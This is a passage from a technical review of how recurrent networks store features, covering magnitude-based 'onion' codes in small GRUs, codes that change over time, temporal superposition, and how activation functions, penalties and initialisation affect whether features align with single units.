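The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In its strong form, networks use no other kind of code. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs that contradict the strong form.

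The networks had to repeat a random sequence of one to nine tokens from a set of 30. After reading the sequence and a start signal, each network produced the tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units. All of them learned the task, although the smallest got only 95% of sequences completely right.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own subspace, a set of directions that held only the token at that position. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state at the end of the input and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They copied the values of the dimensions for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the guess was right, the network should output the second sequence with the tokens at those positions replaced by those from the first. The swap worked well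 only in networks with 512 or more units.

The second hypothesis was that each subspace held a pair of neighbouring tokens. A network that stores pairs can find the next token by looking up the one it has just output, although this lookup alone would not handle repeated tokens. The hypothesis explained the 256-unit networks and partly explained the 128-unit ones, but not the two smallest sizes.

In a 64-unit network, the update gates of all units closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers therefore hypothesized a third kind of code, in which a token's direction encodes which token it is and its magnitude encodes its position. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

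To replace the token at position $j$, they changed the state $h$ to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Here $E$ contains one learned vector per token, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each contain one learned number per unit. The table shows the percentage of interventions of each kind that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Units | One token per subspace | Token pair per subspace | Magnitude |
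|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

### Three tokens at three scales

Suppose the tokens A, B and C each have their own unit, and the network adds the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. As it reads the sequence B, A, B, its state becomes (0, 1, 0), then (0.1, 1, 0), then (0.1, 1.01, 0). To repeat the sequence, it outputs the token with the largest value and subtracts that token at the current scale.

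| State | Largest unit | Output | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1.01, 0) | B | B | 1 from unit B |
| (0.1, 0.01, 0) | A | A | 0.1 from unit A |
| (0, 0.01, 0) | B | B | 0.01 from unit B |

Subtracting 0.1 from unit A and adding 0.1 to unit C changes the second token from A to C. The state becomes (0, 1.01, 0.1), and the network outputs B, C, B.

No linear probe can detect from these states whether the second token is A. If a probe gives unit A the weight $w_A$ and unit B the weight $w_B$, then among sequences with the same third token it must score (A, A) higher than (A, B), which requires $w_A > w_B$. It must also score (B, A) higher than (A, B), so $w_B + 0.1w_A > w_A + 0.1w_B$, which requires $w_B > w_A$ and contradicts the first condition.

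The units still have an exact meaning, since the decimal digits of unit A show every position where A occurred. But reading one digit of a number is nonlinear.

Grouping hidden states by distance would also misrepresent this code. The state for B, A, B is 0.15 away from the state for B, C, C, but 1.41 away from the state for A, A, B. The clusters would therefore separate sequences by their first token but not by their second or third, even though the network can output all three.

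Csordás and colleagues built a similar toy model, in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. All five instances they trained were perfectly accurate. This works because, with any factor below 0.5, all later tokens together contribute less than the current one. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much such a code can hold. The trained GRUs still worked with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The researchers suggest that many units may store redundant copies.

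### How strong the evidence for magnitudes is

The magnitude intervention works at every network size, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses. In the 1,024-unit network, groups of gates close sharply at different times, and each group of units freezes with the token at one position. Csordás and colleagues think the magnitude intervention can imitate this pattern because it learns a separate scale for every unit.

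The argument that the small networks encode sequences by magnitude depends on the failure of the alternatives. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%, while a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time recovered 97%. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential change in scale, reduced the magnitude intervention's success rate from 87% to 21%.

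The search for subspaces can find linear codes even in 64-unit networks. To check this, the researchers trained GRUs of that size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. Interventions on token pairs worked 95% of the time in these networks, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences.

This control also shows that a shortage of units is not the whole explanation. Thirty tokens in nine positions require 270 directions, yet the 64-unit networks without feedback fitted enough overlapping directions into their states to solve the task. Small GRUs seem to use magnitudes when they can use feedback to determine which layer to remove next. The code suits tasks that require reading a memory in order or in reverse, but it does not allow access to arbitrary positions. Csordás and colleagues do not know whether it is useful in networks trained on more realistic tasks.

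This code does not require mixing between memory units. In the toy model, the network adds each scaled token to the old state, and no memory unit affects another. Even the elementwise rule $h_t = 0.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ stores the newest token at scale 1, the previous one at 0.1 and the one before that at 0.01, which is enough to repeat a sequence backwards. Elementwise gating can also assign different positions to different units instead, as it did in the 1,024-unit network.

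### Memories whose code changes over time

In an onion code, a token keeps its direction wherever it occurs in the sequence. In other networks, the direction changes while the network remembers the same thing. The grid test described at the start of the report can detect this by applying a probe from one time step at all the others. A stable code gives high accuracy throughout the grid. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) discusses a mechanism in which a memory passes along a chain of units that become active one after another. In that case, probes work only at neighbouring steps. If a unit reverses its response, a probe on that unit becomes systematically wrong.

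Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read grammatical number from the cell state of an LSTM language model at one time step, then tested them at others. Their sentences had five words between subject and verb. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other steps, while probes trained on the words in between worked well across those words. The researchers concluded that the LSTM has a short-lived code for number around the subject and a more lasting one afterwards.

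However, a single probe trained on all steps together reached an average accuracy of 91% on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one, so one fixed direction captured much of the information. Lakretz and colleagues' analysis of the same LSTM suggests that the separate probes transferred less well because a probe trained at the subject may rely on the short-range units, which switch at the next noun. A probe's failure to transfer shows that its own direction does not keep encoding number, but another direction or even a single unit, such as one of the two long-range number units, may still do so.

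A code that changes over time can also help a network perform its task. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) optimised networks of 50 units to remember which of six cues they had received. When the recurrent weights were constrained to be symmetric, a probe trained late in the delay also worked early in the delay. Without this constraint, the probe worked poorly at early times because the best initial states were nearly at right angles to the states that later held the memory.

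A linear network with two units shows the advantage. Let its recurrent matrix be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a cue writes 1 into unit 1, the state stays at (1, 0). If it writes 1 into unit 2 instead, the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), then to (3, 0.25), and approaches (4, 0). The second input is the same size but leaves a memory four times as strong. Here, a probe trained on late states would read unit 1, which is still zero just after the cue.

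The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is $(1, 4)$ and the right eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, so the most effective input lies 76 degrees from the direction that stores the memory. In a symmetric network these two directions are the same. They are also the same in an elementwise network, where both lie along the axis of one unit, so this advantage of changing the code requires mixing between units.

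### Protecting a memory from new input

A changing code can also prevent new input from overwriting a memory. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025) trained networks to remember a direction between 0 and 360 degrees while a second, irrelevant direction appeared during the delay. Networks trained without distractors remembered a direction to within 10 degrees on average, but failed when a distractor appeared.

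In the networks trained with distractors, most units preferred one direction while the cue was present and another at the end of the delay. The researchers measured how strongly the input for a given direction excited the units that preferred that direction at that moment. In one network, this strength fell from 0.02 during the cue to 0.001 at the end of the delay, although the weights stayed the same. Across 20 networks, it fell to an average of 6.2% of its initial value, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A distractor's input still reached the memory units, but it no longer matched the pattern in which they stored the memory.

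In the extreme case, some units invert their preference. Suppose a cue activates 100 units equally, and then 55 keep their sign and 45 reverse it. A distractor of the same kind pushes all 100 units in the same direction, so its effects on the stored pattern largely cancel. Its overlap with that pattern is $(55 - 45)/100 = 0.1$, so it acts on the memory at a tenth of its full strength. The first cue overlaps just as weakly, but it arrives when the network holds no memory, and the recurrent weights can amplify its small effect into a full memory.

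A probe trained during the cue on one of the 45 inverting units would be wrong every time during the delay. A probe that weighted all 100 units equally would still have the right sign, but its signal would be a tenth as strong. A fixed direction can therefore retain some information even when many units invert, although noise may make it useless.

Zahorodnii and colleagues hand-designed a network that works this way, and its input strength fell to about 10%. In the networks they trained, units changed preference by widely varying angles instead of inverting cleanly. Clear inversion did occur in neurons from a macaque brain area that processes visual motion, where the changes clustered around 0 and 180 degrees.

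In a purely elementwise network without input, each unit's value depends only on its own earlier value. If that dependence is increasing, the unit's preferred direction stays the same. If it is decreasing, as with a negative weight from the unit onto itself, the new preferred direction is the one that previously produced the lowest value. An elementwise network can therefore invert a unit's preferred direction, but shifting it by 70 degrees requires mixing in signals from other units.

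A network can also protect a memory without changing its code. Zahorodnii and colleagues designed another network in which input passed through a group of gate units that the memory units switched off. Its memory units kept their preferred directions, and it performed about as well as the trained networks. An LSTM or GRU can do something similar by closing its input or update gate. The gate acts elementwise on the memory, although mixing may still be necessary to determine when it should close.

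### Old inputs in a shared space

A network that remembers several inputs must keep them distinct. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compare each object with the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. The networks used "chronological memory subspaces" to separate objects from different times. Different stimuli entered memory through the same transformation, but the transformations that protected them from distractors changed over time.

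*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) finds that networks that must remember a sequence arrange their states on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, whose geometry changes during the task. Rotating the probe would not capture this kind of change.

If the state is too small for separate subspaces, the inputs have to overlap. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, study this with networks that must output, at every step, the input from $k$ steps ago. In a linear network with recurrent matrix $V$ and input weights $w_0$, the state is

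$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} w_s\, x_{t-s}, \qquad w_s = V^s w_0$$

An input that arrived $s$ steps ago therefore lies along $w_s$. A network that must reproduce inputs after five steps needs six such directions, one for each age from zero to five. If it has only two units, these directions have to overlap, which Sharma and colleagues call temporal superposition. The input from three steps ago always lies along $w_3$, but any particular input changes direction as it ages.

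Inputs can interfere in two ways. In projection interference, an input from the wrong time step contributes to the output. In composition interference, several inputs add up to a state that looks like a different input.

If a ReLU follows the readout, projection interference matters only when it is positive. For rare inputs, the expected error at each step, once the first output is due, is roughly proportional to

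$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(y \cdot w_k) - 1\big)^2 + \sum_{s \neq k} \mathrm{ReLU}(y \cdot w_s)^2$$

where $y$ is the readout vector. The first term is zero if the network outputs the right input at full strength. Directions with a negative projection onto $y$ add nothing to the second term, so the network can put other ages there without cost.

The 90-degree rotation from the discussion of mixing is an example. Suppose each step also multiplies the state by 0.7, and the readout gives an input of age three a weight of 1. The table shows how much an input of 1 contributes at each age before the ReLU.

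| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | −2.04 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.49 | 0 | 0.24 |

An isolated input produces the right output after three steps and a false output of 0.24 after seven. But if another input of 1 arrives two steps after the first, the total is $1 - 2.04 = -1.04$ when the first input's output is due, and the ReLU sets the output to zero. The arrangement therefore works only if inputs are rare.

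Sharma and colleagues found the same dependence in two-unit networks with linear updates and a ReLU readout. When inputs were rare, the directions from $w_0$ to $w_k$ covered about 270 degrees and passed through the half-plane opposite the readout, as in the example. They covered only about 90 degrees when inputs were frequent, and the change between the two arrangements was abrupt.

Networks with a ReLU in the update made better use of the free half-plane. They placed every input not yet due for output inside it and left only the due input outside. They could also forget an input at once by making its contribution negative, so that the ReLU erased it at the next step, whereas a linear network can only let old inputs fade. The directions often clustered in the quadrant where both units are positive, because the ReLU gives the network a privileged basis.

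### Trading features for time

Sharma and colleagues then gave two-unit networks five input features of unequal importance. A feature is useful in this task only if the network holds it for the whole delay, so the networks either kept a feature that long or dropped it.

| Delay in steps | Features kept | Directions per feature | Total directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
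| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The total stayed between four and six, so the networks stored fewer features when they stored them for longer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how to measure the share of a dimension that each direction occupies. An isolated direction has a share of 1, overlap with other directions reduces that share, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of units. Six directions in a two-unit network therefore have an average share of at most one third.

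Sharma and colleagues also saw this strategy in larger networks, which had 100 units and were trained to reproduce 75 features after two steps. Doing this completely would take 225 directions. The best networks again put their largest unwanted contributions where the ReLU removed them. The researchers acknowledge that inputs may not be rare enough in other tasks, and that their task only requires a network to reproduce inputs, not to manipulate them.

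The overlap between the directions that store inputs of different ages comes from the demand for memory, and it can occur even when the units don't mix. According to *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), a hidden dimension with eigenvalue $\beta$ weights an input of age $s$ in proportion to $\beta^s$. If an input enters two elementwise units equally, and their decay factors are 0.9 and 0.5, they therefore store it at age $s$ along $(0.9^s, 0.5^s)$. The directions for all ages lie within a 45-degree wedge, so they overlap heavily.

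Mixing gives a network more freedom to arrange the directions. Without mixing, a readout $a\,0.9^s + b\,0.5^s$ of two units can change sign only once as the age $s$ increases. It can be positive for only the newest input, but it cannot be positive at only one later age. Two units that rotate into each other can suppress the contributions from ages on both sides of the target, as in the example above, where the contribution is zero at ages two and four. Elementwise gates could write successive inputs into different units, but the unit holding the input of a given age would then change over time, and a fixed readout could not follow it.

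With enough units, mixing can remove all the overlap. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a larger version of the delay line from the discussion of mixing, with a fixed recurrent matrix and a separate block of units for each past step. Remembering 100 steps with ten numbers each therefore takes 1,000 units.

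## What training does to the alignment of units with features

Some trained networks store a feature in a single dedicated unit, such as the number units Lakretz and colleagues found, while others spread it over many units. Training usually begins from random weights, so these arrangements must develop during training. A network that keeps running totals is the easiest case for working out how they develop.

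### A linear network with one running total

Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to add up a stream of numbers while older numbers slowly fade. If the input at time $t$ is $a_t$, the correct total is $A_t = \gamma(A_{t-1} + a_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a decay factor below 1. Their linear network is

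$$h_t = V(h_{t-1} + a_t\,e), \qquad y_t = d \cdot h_t$$

The input weight vector $e$ and readout weight vector $d$ are random and fixed, so training changes only the recurrent matrix $V$. In further experiments, training $e$ and $d$ as well did not qualitatively change how the networks represented the totals.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this network, every change to $V$ is a weighted sum of matrices of the form

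$$(V^\top)^m d\,(V^k e)^\top$$

If $V$ starts at zero, only the matrix with $m = k = 0$ is nonzero, so the first step makes $V$ a multiple of $de^\top$. The matrix $de^\top$ sends every vector to a multiple of $d$, and its transpose sends every vector to a multiple of $e$. Later steps can therefore add only multiples of $dd^\top$, $de^\top$, $ed^\top$ and $ee^\top$, so the hidden state stays in the plane containing $e$ and $d$ throughout training.

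After training, the state is always the running total multiplied by a fixed vector in this plane. Both $e$ and $d$ have nonzero weights for every unit, so that vector normally does too, and every unit therefore carries the total. Training on sequences of three numbers is enough to produce a network that works for sequences of any length. Small random starting weights lead to nearly the same solution, because training substantially changes only one eigenvalue of $V$ and leaves the rest of the matrix mostly unchanged.

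### Two totals in two units

A network can also track a second stream $b_t$ with its own total $B_t$, input vector and readout vector. Fanthomme and Monasson show that the trained state is then a sum of two fixed vectors, one multiplied by $A_t$ and the other by $B_t$, so each unit normally carries a mixture of both totals.

A network with two units is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the two streams are independent and equally variable, the decay factors are 0.9 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, and each total's readout weights equal its input weights:

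$$e_A = d_A = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad e_B = d_B = (0.6,\ -0.8)$$

Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the recurrent matrix in the form $V = p\,e_A e_A^\top + q\,e_B e_B^\top$. An input to $A$ contributes $p^k$ to the output after $k$ applications of $V$, and the correct contribution is $0.9^k$, so $p$ rises to 0.9. In the same way, $q$ rises to 0.5. The result is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.756 & 0.192 \\ 0.192 & 0.644 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_t = (0.8A_t + 0.6B_t,\ \ 0.6A_t - 0.8B_t)$$

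Both units have mixed selectivity. If we instead choose $e_A = d_A = (1, 0)$ and $e_B = d_B = (0, 1)$, the same training gives

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_t = (A_t,\ B_t)$$

Now each unit carries one total. The numbers $p$ and $q$ follow the same path in both networks, so the networks learn equally fast and make the same errors at every stage. Gradient descent has no bias toward either code, because rotating the input and readout vectors of a linear network rotates the solution with them.

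In this example, units can have mixed selectivity even when the recurrent update does not mix them. If both totals have a decay factor of 0.9, the recurrent matrix is 0.9 times the identity in both networks, and neither unit affects the other. Each unit of the first network still carries both totals, because the input weights send both streams to both units.

### Separate populations

The same derivation applies to larger networks in which each total has its own group of units. Let $e_A$ and $d_A$ be nonzero only in the first half of the units, and $e_B$ and $d_B$ only in the second half. The first training step then adds weights within each half but none between the halves. An input to $A$ therefore cannot affect the readout for $B$. The task requires this separation, so no error arises that would make later steps connect the halves. The recurrent matrix stays block-diagonal, with two separate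 populations of units.

This depends on the two streams being independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the input to $B$ helps predict the total $A$ early in training, so the first step already connects the two halves.

Fanthomme and Monasson tested separate groups of units in ReLU networks and found the same block-diagonal structure. Separating only the input weights or only the readout weights did not prevent mixed selectivity. When they let the groups overlap slightly, the shared units carried both totals, while each of the others still carried one. None of these restrictions noticeably affected the networks' accuracy or learning.

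In one derivation, units usually mix features because far more of the possible solutions have mixed units than pure ones when the input and readout weights have no structure. An LSTM normally starts with input and readout weights spread over all its units, so the derivation predicts mixed units, which makes the pure units in language networks more surprising. However, it leaves out gates and nonlinearities, and either could favour a different code.

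### What the activation function changes

A ReLU unit cannot store a negative number. In Fanthomme and Monasson's ReLU networks with a single total, most units were therefore active only when the total was positive or only when it was negative. About 5% were active in both cases or in neither. With two totals, a unit's value was close to

$$h^i = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_A^i A + s_B^i B)$$

where $s_A^i$ and $s_B^i$ are the weights that unit $i$ gives to the two totals. The pair $(s_A^i, s_B^i)$ points at some angle in the plane, with multiples of 90 degrees corresponding to units that follow only one total. Across the 1,000 units of a ReLU network, the angles were evenly distributed, so the units had no tendency to specialise.

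Even so, many units in such a network would look selective. With evenly distributed angles, 22% of the units would lie within 10 degrees of an axis, where one total is more than five times the other. A researcher who displayed only the clearest cases could choose from over 200 units.

In networks with a steep sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, the angles instead clustered around multiples of 90 degrees. Fanthomme and Monasson don't explain this, but suggest that it may have to do with learning. One possible reason is that a ReLU network can pass on a mixture of totals without distorting it, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ for any combination $z$. A sigmoid distorts the mixture, so the effect of one total on the unit depends on the other. Other units then have to cancel this interaction, which isn't necessary if the unit follows only one total.

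### Three activation functions on three tasks

The most systematic comparison comes from Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. They trained networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, either with unrestricted recurrent weights or under Dale's law, the biological rule that each unit's outgoing weights are either all positive or all negative. For each of these six types, they trained 100 networks and analysed the best 50.

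In the first task, a context-dependent decision, a network received evidence about motion and colour, with a cue for which of the two mattered, and had to answer "left" or "right". In the second, it had to respond after a signal if an earlier input was above 0.5. In the third, it had to remember a number and reproduce it after a delay.

To compare units, Tolmachev and Engel recorded each unit's activity at every time step of every trial and used principal component analysis to reduce each unit's record to a few numbers. These numbers served as coordinates, so units with similar responses lay close together. On the decision task, the units of ReLU and sigmoid networks formed a cross, while those of tanh networks formed a large central cluster with a few distant outliers.

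In a cross, most units follow one of two response patterns and few follow both. A random rotation of the state would turn the cross into a round cloud, because each new unit would combine many old ones. The cross suggests that the units of ReLU and sigmoid networks align with the main response patterns better than random directions do. But a response pattern may not correspond to a feature with a name, because principal components can combine several features.

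Tolmachev and Engel also measured the distance between whole sets of units, after aligning the sets as closely as possible. On all three tasks, networks with the same activation function clustered together, and tanh networks were separate from the rest. ReLU and sigmoid networks were usually closer to each other than to tanh networks, but on the second and third tasks sigmoid networks were often as far from ReLU networks as from tanh networks. Dale's law made less difference than the activation function, and almost none in tanh networks. Untrained networks already differed by activation function, and training increased the differences.

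### Selecting a signal by silence or by saturation

Networks with different activation functions also used different mechanisms. Tolmachev and Engel took the ten best networks of each type and fitted a much smaller network to each one, requiring it to reproduce both the original's activity and its outputs. In the small models of ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context cue inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant signal. In the models of tanh networks, the cue pushed the nodes for the irrelevant signal close to +1, where further input hardly changes them, and the nodes for the relevant signal towards −1, where input can raise them.

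A simplified version with one node shows how this affects selectivity. Suppose a ReLU node receives a signal of strength $m$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$ when the signal is relevant and $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 2)$ when it is not. Under the same two conditions, a tanh node computes $\tanh(m - 2)$ and $\tanh(m + 2)$, respectively.

| Signal strength | ReLU, relevant | ReLU, irrelevant | tanh, relevant | tanh, irrelevant |
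|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The ReLU node is active only if its signal is present. The tanh node jumps between −0.96 and 0.96 when the context changes, even without a signal, so it carries context as well as the signal. If training covered strengths up to 2, the last row also shows how the mechanisms differ on inputs stronger than those in training, because the irrelevant signal gets through the ReLU node. Tolmachev and Engel found the same contrast in the full networks, where strong irrelevant signals biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks.

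The nodes of the small models correspond to directions in the full networks, not to single units. The small models explained between 71% and 92% of the variance in the full networks' activity. They are stronger evidence for the account of how the networks select a signal than for any claim about a particular unit.

A count of selective units is also hard to interpret without knowing which kinds it includes. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports four kinds of mixed-selective unit in a network trained on a similar decision task. The first three kinds respond to different values of one variable: both context cues (11.6% of units), both colours (11.3%) or both directions of motion (21.8%). Only the fourth kind (21.6%) combines a context cue with a sensory signal, which is closer to mixed selectivity in the sense of responding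 to several unrelated features.

Tanh does not always make units harder to read. Tolmachev and Engel point out that a tanh network can store three independent bits with one bit in each of three units, like the one-unit network described earlier. A single ReLU unit cannot store a bit this way, so a ReLU network has to spread each bit over several units. How well features align with units therefore seems to depend on whether a single unit with the given nonlinearity can do what the task requires of a feature.

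### Rotating the nonlinearity

Switching activation functions changes many things at once, so a more direct test of whether a privileged basis attracts activity is to move the basis and see whether the activity follows. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this by designing activation functions that act along axes other than those of the units.

The method takes two of the privileged directions and rotates a test vector through the plane they define. At each angle, it counts the share of the network's activation vectors that lie close to the test vector:

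$$f(\theta) = \text{share of activations } v \text{ with } \frac{v \cdot b(\theta)}{\lVert v \rVert} \geq 0.9$$

The test vector $b(\theta)$ has length 1, and a threshold of 0.9 includes everything within about 26 degrees of it. If activity clusters around the privileged directions, the share rises each time the test vector passes one of them.

In one example, Bird gave a layer of 24 neurons 48 privileged directions, chosen so that they would seldom coincide with the neurons' own axes. Before training, the share of activations inside the measuring cone was very low. After training, it rose and fell as the cone moved towards and away from the privileged directions, in some planes by about 90% of the dataset. A cone of this width contains less than a billionth of all directions in 24 dimensions, so chance could not produce such a concentration. Across the networks tested, activity clustered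 around the directions that the activation function favoured, and not around the neurons when these directions lay elsewhere.

Bird also left out the activation function before the layer under study, so that its limited range could not directly shape the activity there. To avoid favouring any axes in other ways, he used random starting weights with no preferred direction and a plain form of gradient descent. Normalisation, regularisation and some other optimisers might favour particular axes. Adam, for example, which many researchers use for recurrent networks, scales each weight's step separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates even in a linear network.

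These networks were non-recurrent autoencoders, trained to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs. The results support the idea that nonlinearities cause activity to align with units, but a recurrent network must also keep its state usable over many steps. One could repeat the experiment in a recurrent network by applying tanh along rotated axes and checking whether features such as grammatical number align with those axes.

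Clustering also doesn't show that a direction has a simple meaning, since unrelated images can cluster around the same direction. Bird therefore repeated the measurement on groups of images that people would recognise as a category, and found some neurons that responded to a single category.

### Starting at the identity

Initialising the recurrent matrix to the identity instead of to random values reduces the initial mixing between units. Each unit then keeps its old value and adds its weighted input. The identity matrix is the same in every rotated basis, so it does not itself favour aligning features with individual units.

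The earlier derivation for Fanthomme and Monasson's linear network needs only a small change if $V$ starts at the identity. Training then adds combinations of the same four matrices to the identity, and the hidden state again stays in the plane of $e$ and $d$. If the input and readout weights are spread over all units, every unit still carries every total, and if each total has its own group of units, the groups stay separate. Starting at the identity changes how long the network initially remembers, but the input and readout weights still determine how units align with the totals.

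A nonlinear network could behave differently, because its units are special even when its starting matrix is not. Tolmachev and Engel trained networks whose units became specialised without starting that way. For the networks without Dale's law, they drew the recurrent weights from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, then rescaled the matrix. All units therefore began with similar connections, and the differences between them in the trained networks must have developed largely during training.

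### Penalties that favour separate units

Researchers often add a penalty on the sum of squared hidden-state activity to the training objective. Rotating the hidden state does not change this sum, so the penalty favours no particular axes in a linear or tanh network, but it does favour particular axes in a network whose units cannot be negative.

Suppose two ReLU units store independent features $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With one feature per unit, the mean sum of squared activity is 1. A 45-degree rotation gives the code

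$$\left(\frac{A + B}{\sqrt 2},\ \frac{A - B}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

The second unit would have to be −0.71 when only $B$ is present, which ReLU does not allow. Adding 0.71 to that unit keeps it from going negative, and readout weights of the same size as before, with an adjusted constant, can still recover both features. But the mean sum of squared activity rises by 0.5, to 1.5. This increase stays the same if the features become rarer, so when each is present only 5% of the time, the mean is 0.6 for the mixed code and 0.1 for the aligned code.

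Tolmachev and Engel trained all their architectures with a penalty on squared activity. This penalty would favour aligned codes in ReLU and sigmoid networks, whose units cannot be negative, but not in tanh networks, which is the pattern they found. It may also help explain why their ReLU units formed a cross while those of Fanthomme and Monasson, who did not use such a penalty, showed no preferred angles. Because every architecture had the penalty, comparing them does not separate its effect from that of the activation function.

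A second penalty in the same study discouraged overlap between the weights of different input channels. Because all the input weights were non-negative, the weight vectors of two channels could be perpendicular only if no unit had a positive weight in both. The penalty therefore pushed each channel towards its own set of units, which is part of the condition that led to separate populations in the running-total networks.

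A penalty on absolute values instead of squares depends on how the code is rotated relative to the units, even in a tanh network. But it favours separate units only for features that are absent often enough. If units can be negative and no shift is necessary, aligning the two-feature code above with the units lowers the penalty only if each feature is present less than 59% of the time.

One can also penalise the information that each unit carries, measured by its entropy $H$. For any hidden state with discrete values,

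$$\sum_j H(h^j) \geq H(h)$$

and the two sides are equal only if the units are independent of one another. The aligned code for $A$ and $B$ carries one bit in each unit, or two in total. In the mixed code, each unit carries 1.5 bits, as in the first section's example, so the network pays for three. Disentangled recurrent networks use this idea by adding noise to each unit and penalising the information that gets through. Such a penalty favours independent quantities, which need not be the ones that people have names for. If plural subjects were more common inside quotation marks, for example, the cheapest code might not give each of these features its own unit.

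*Targeted Neural Dynamical Modeling* (2021) applies a similar penalty to two groups of variables in a model of brain recordings, one for activity related to an animal's behaviour and the other for the remaining activity. In an example with two variables in each group, a strong penalty on shared information reduced the information about behaviour in the second group. The researchers note that they did not test the penalty exhaustively. The penalty also lets variables within a group mix, so it separates the groups without making single variables interpretable.

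### Differences between training runs

Networks with the same architecture and task can still differ because the random seed determines their starting weights. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 10,000 networks, each with two tanh units, from different random weights. Each network's state started at $(1, 0)$ and had to reach $(0, 1)$ after a fixed time. The starting weights determined whether a network learned a stable fixed point near the target, circled near it indefinitely, or passed through it before fading to zero.

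They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks, such as reproducing the interval between two pulses. All the networks solved their tasks, but they used several mechanisms, and the differences became clearer on inputs outside the training range. The mechanism also depended on architecture, since the most common solution among GRUs for reproducing intervals never appeared among the 400 plain networks.

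*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* reports much more agreement. Standard networks formed line attractors with all ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and one network's activity predicted another's almost perfectly. Turner and colleagues chose tasks that allow varied solutions, and on a similar task that involved adding up a signal, they also found differences of degree rather than of kind.

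Neither study shows whether features align with the same units, or with single units at all. *Discovering alternative solutions* measures similarity by fitting a matrix that converts one network's activity into another's, and this measure is designed to ignore rotations. It would give the two running-total networks above a perfect score, although one has a unit for each total and the other has none. Evidence about units comes from studies that retrained networks and looked for the units again. The same kinds of units reappeared in the studies of the sentiment unit and the Sokoban networks' movement channels, which suggests that the architecture and task favoured them.

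### Following a known unit through training

A more direct experiment would start with a recurrent network whose units have known meanings, train it further, and measure how well each unit still tracks its feature. Fanthomme and Monasson started from zero or random weights. Tolmachev and Engel started from random weights, as did Turner and colleagues, so none of them ran this test. The networks that ARC built by hand to find the second-largest number would suit this experiment because every neuron in them has a known role.

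The symmetries discussed earlier suggest how training might affect alignment. In a linear network whose weights can all change, rotating the code doesn't change the error, so if features drift out of alignment with their units as the network learns something new, nothing corrects the drift. In a network whose units often saturate or switch off, rotating the code generally changes the error, so further training could restore the alignment or destroy it, depending on which code suits the task.

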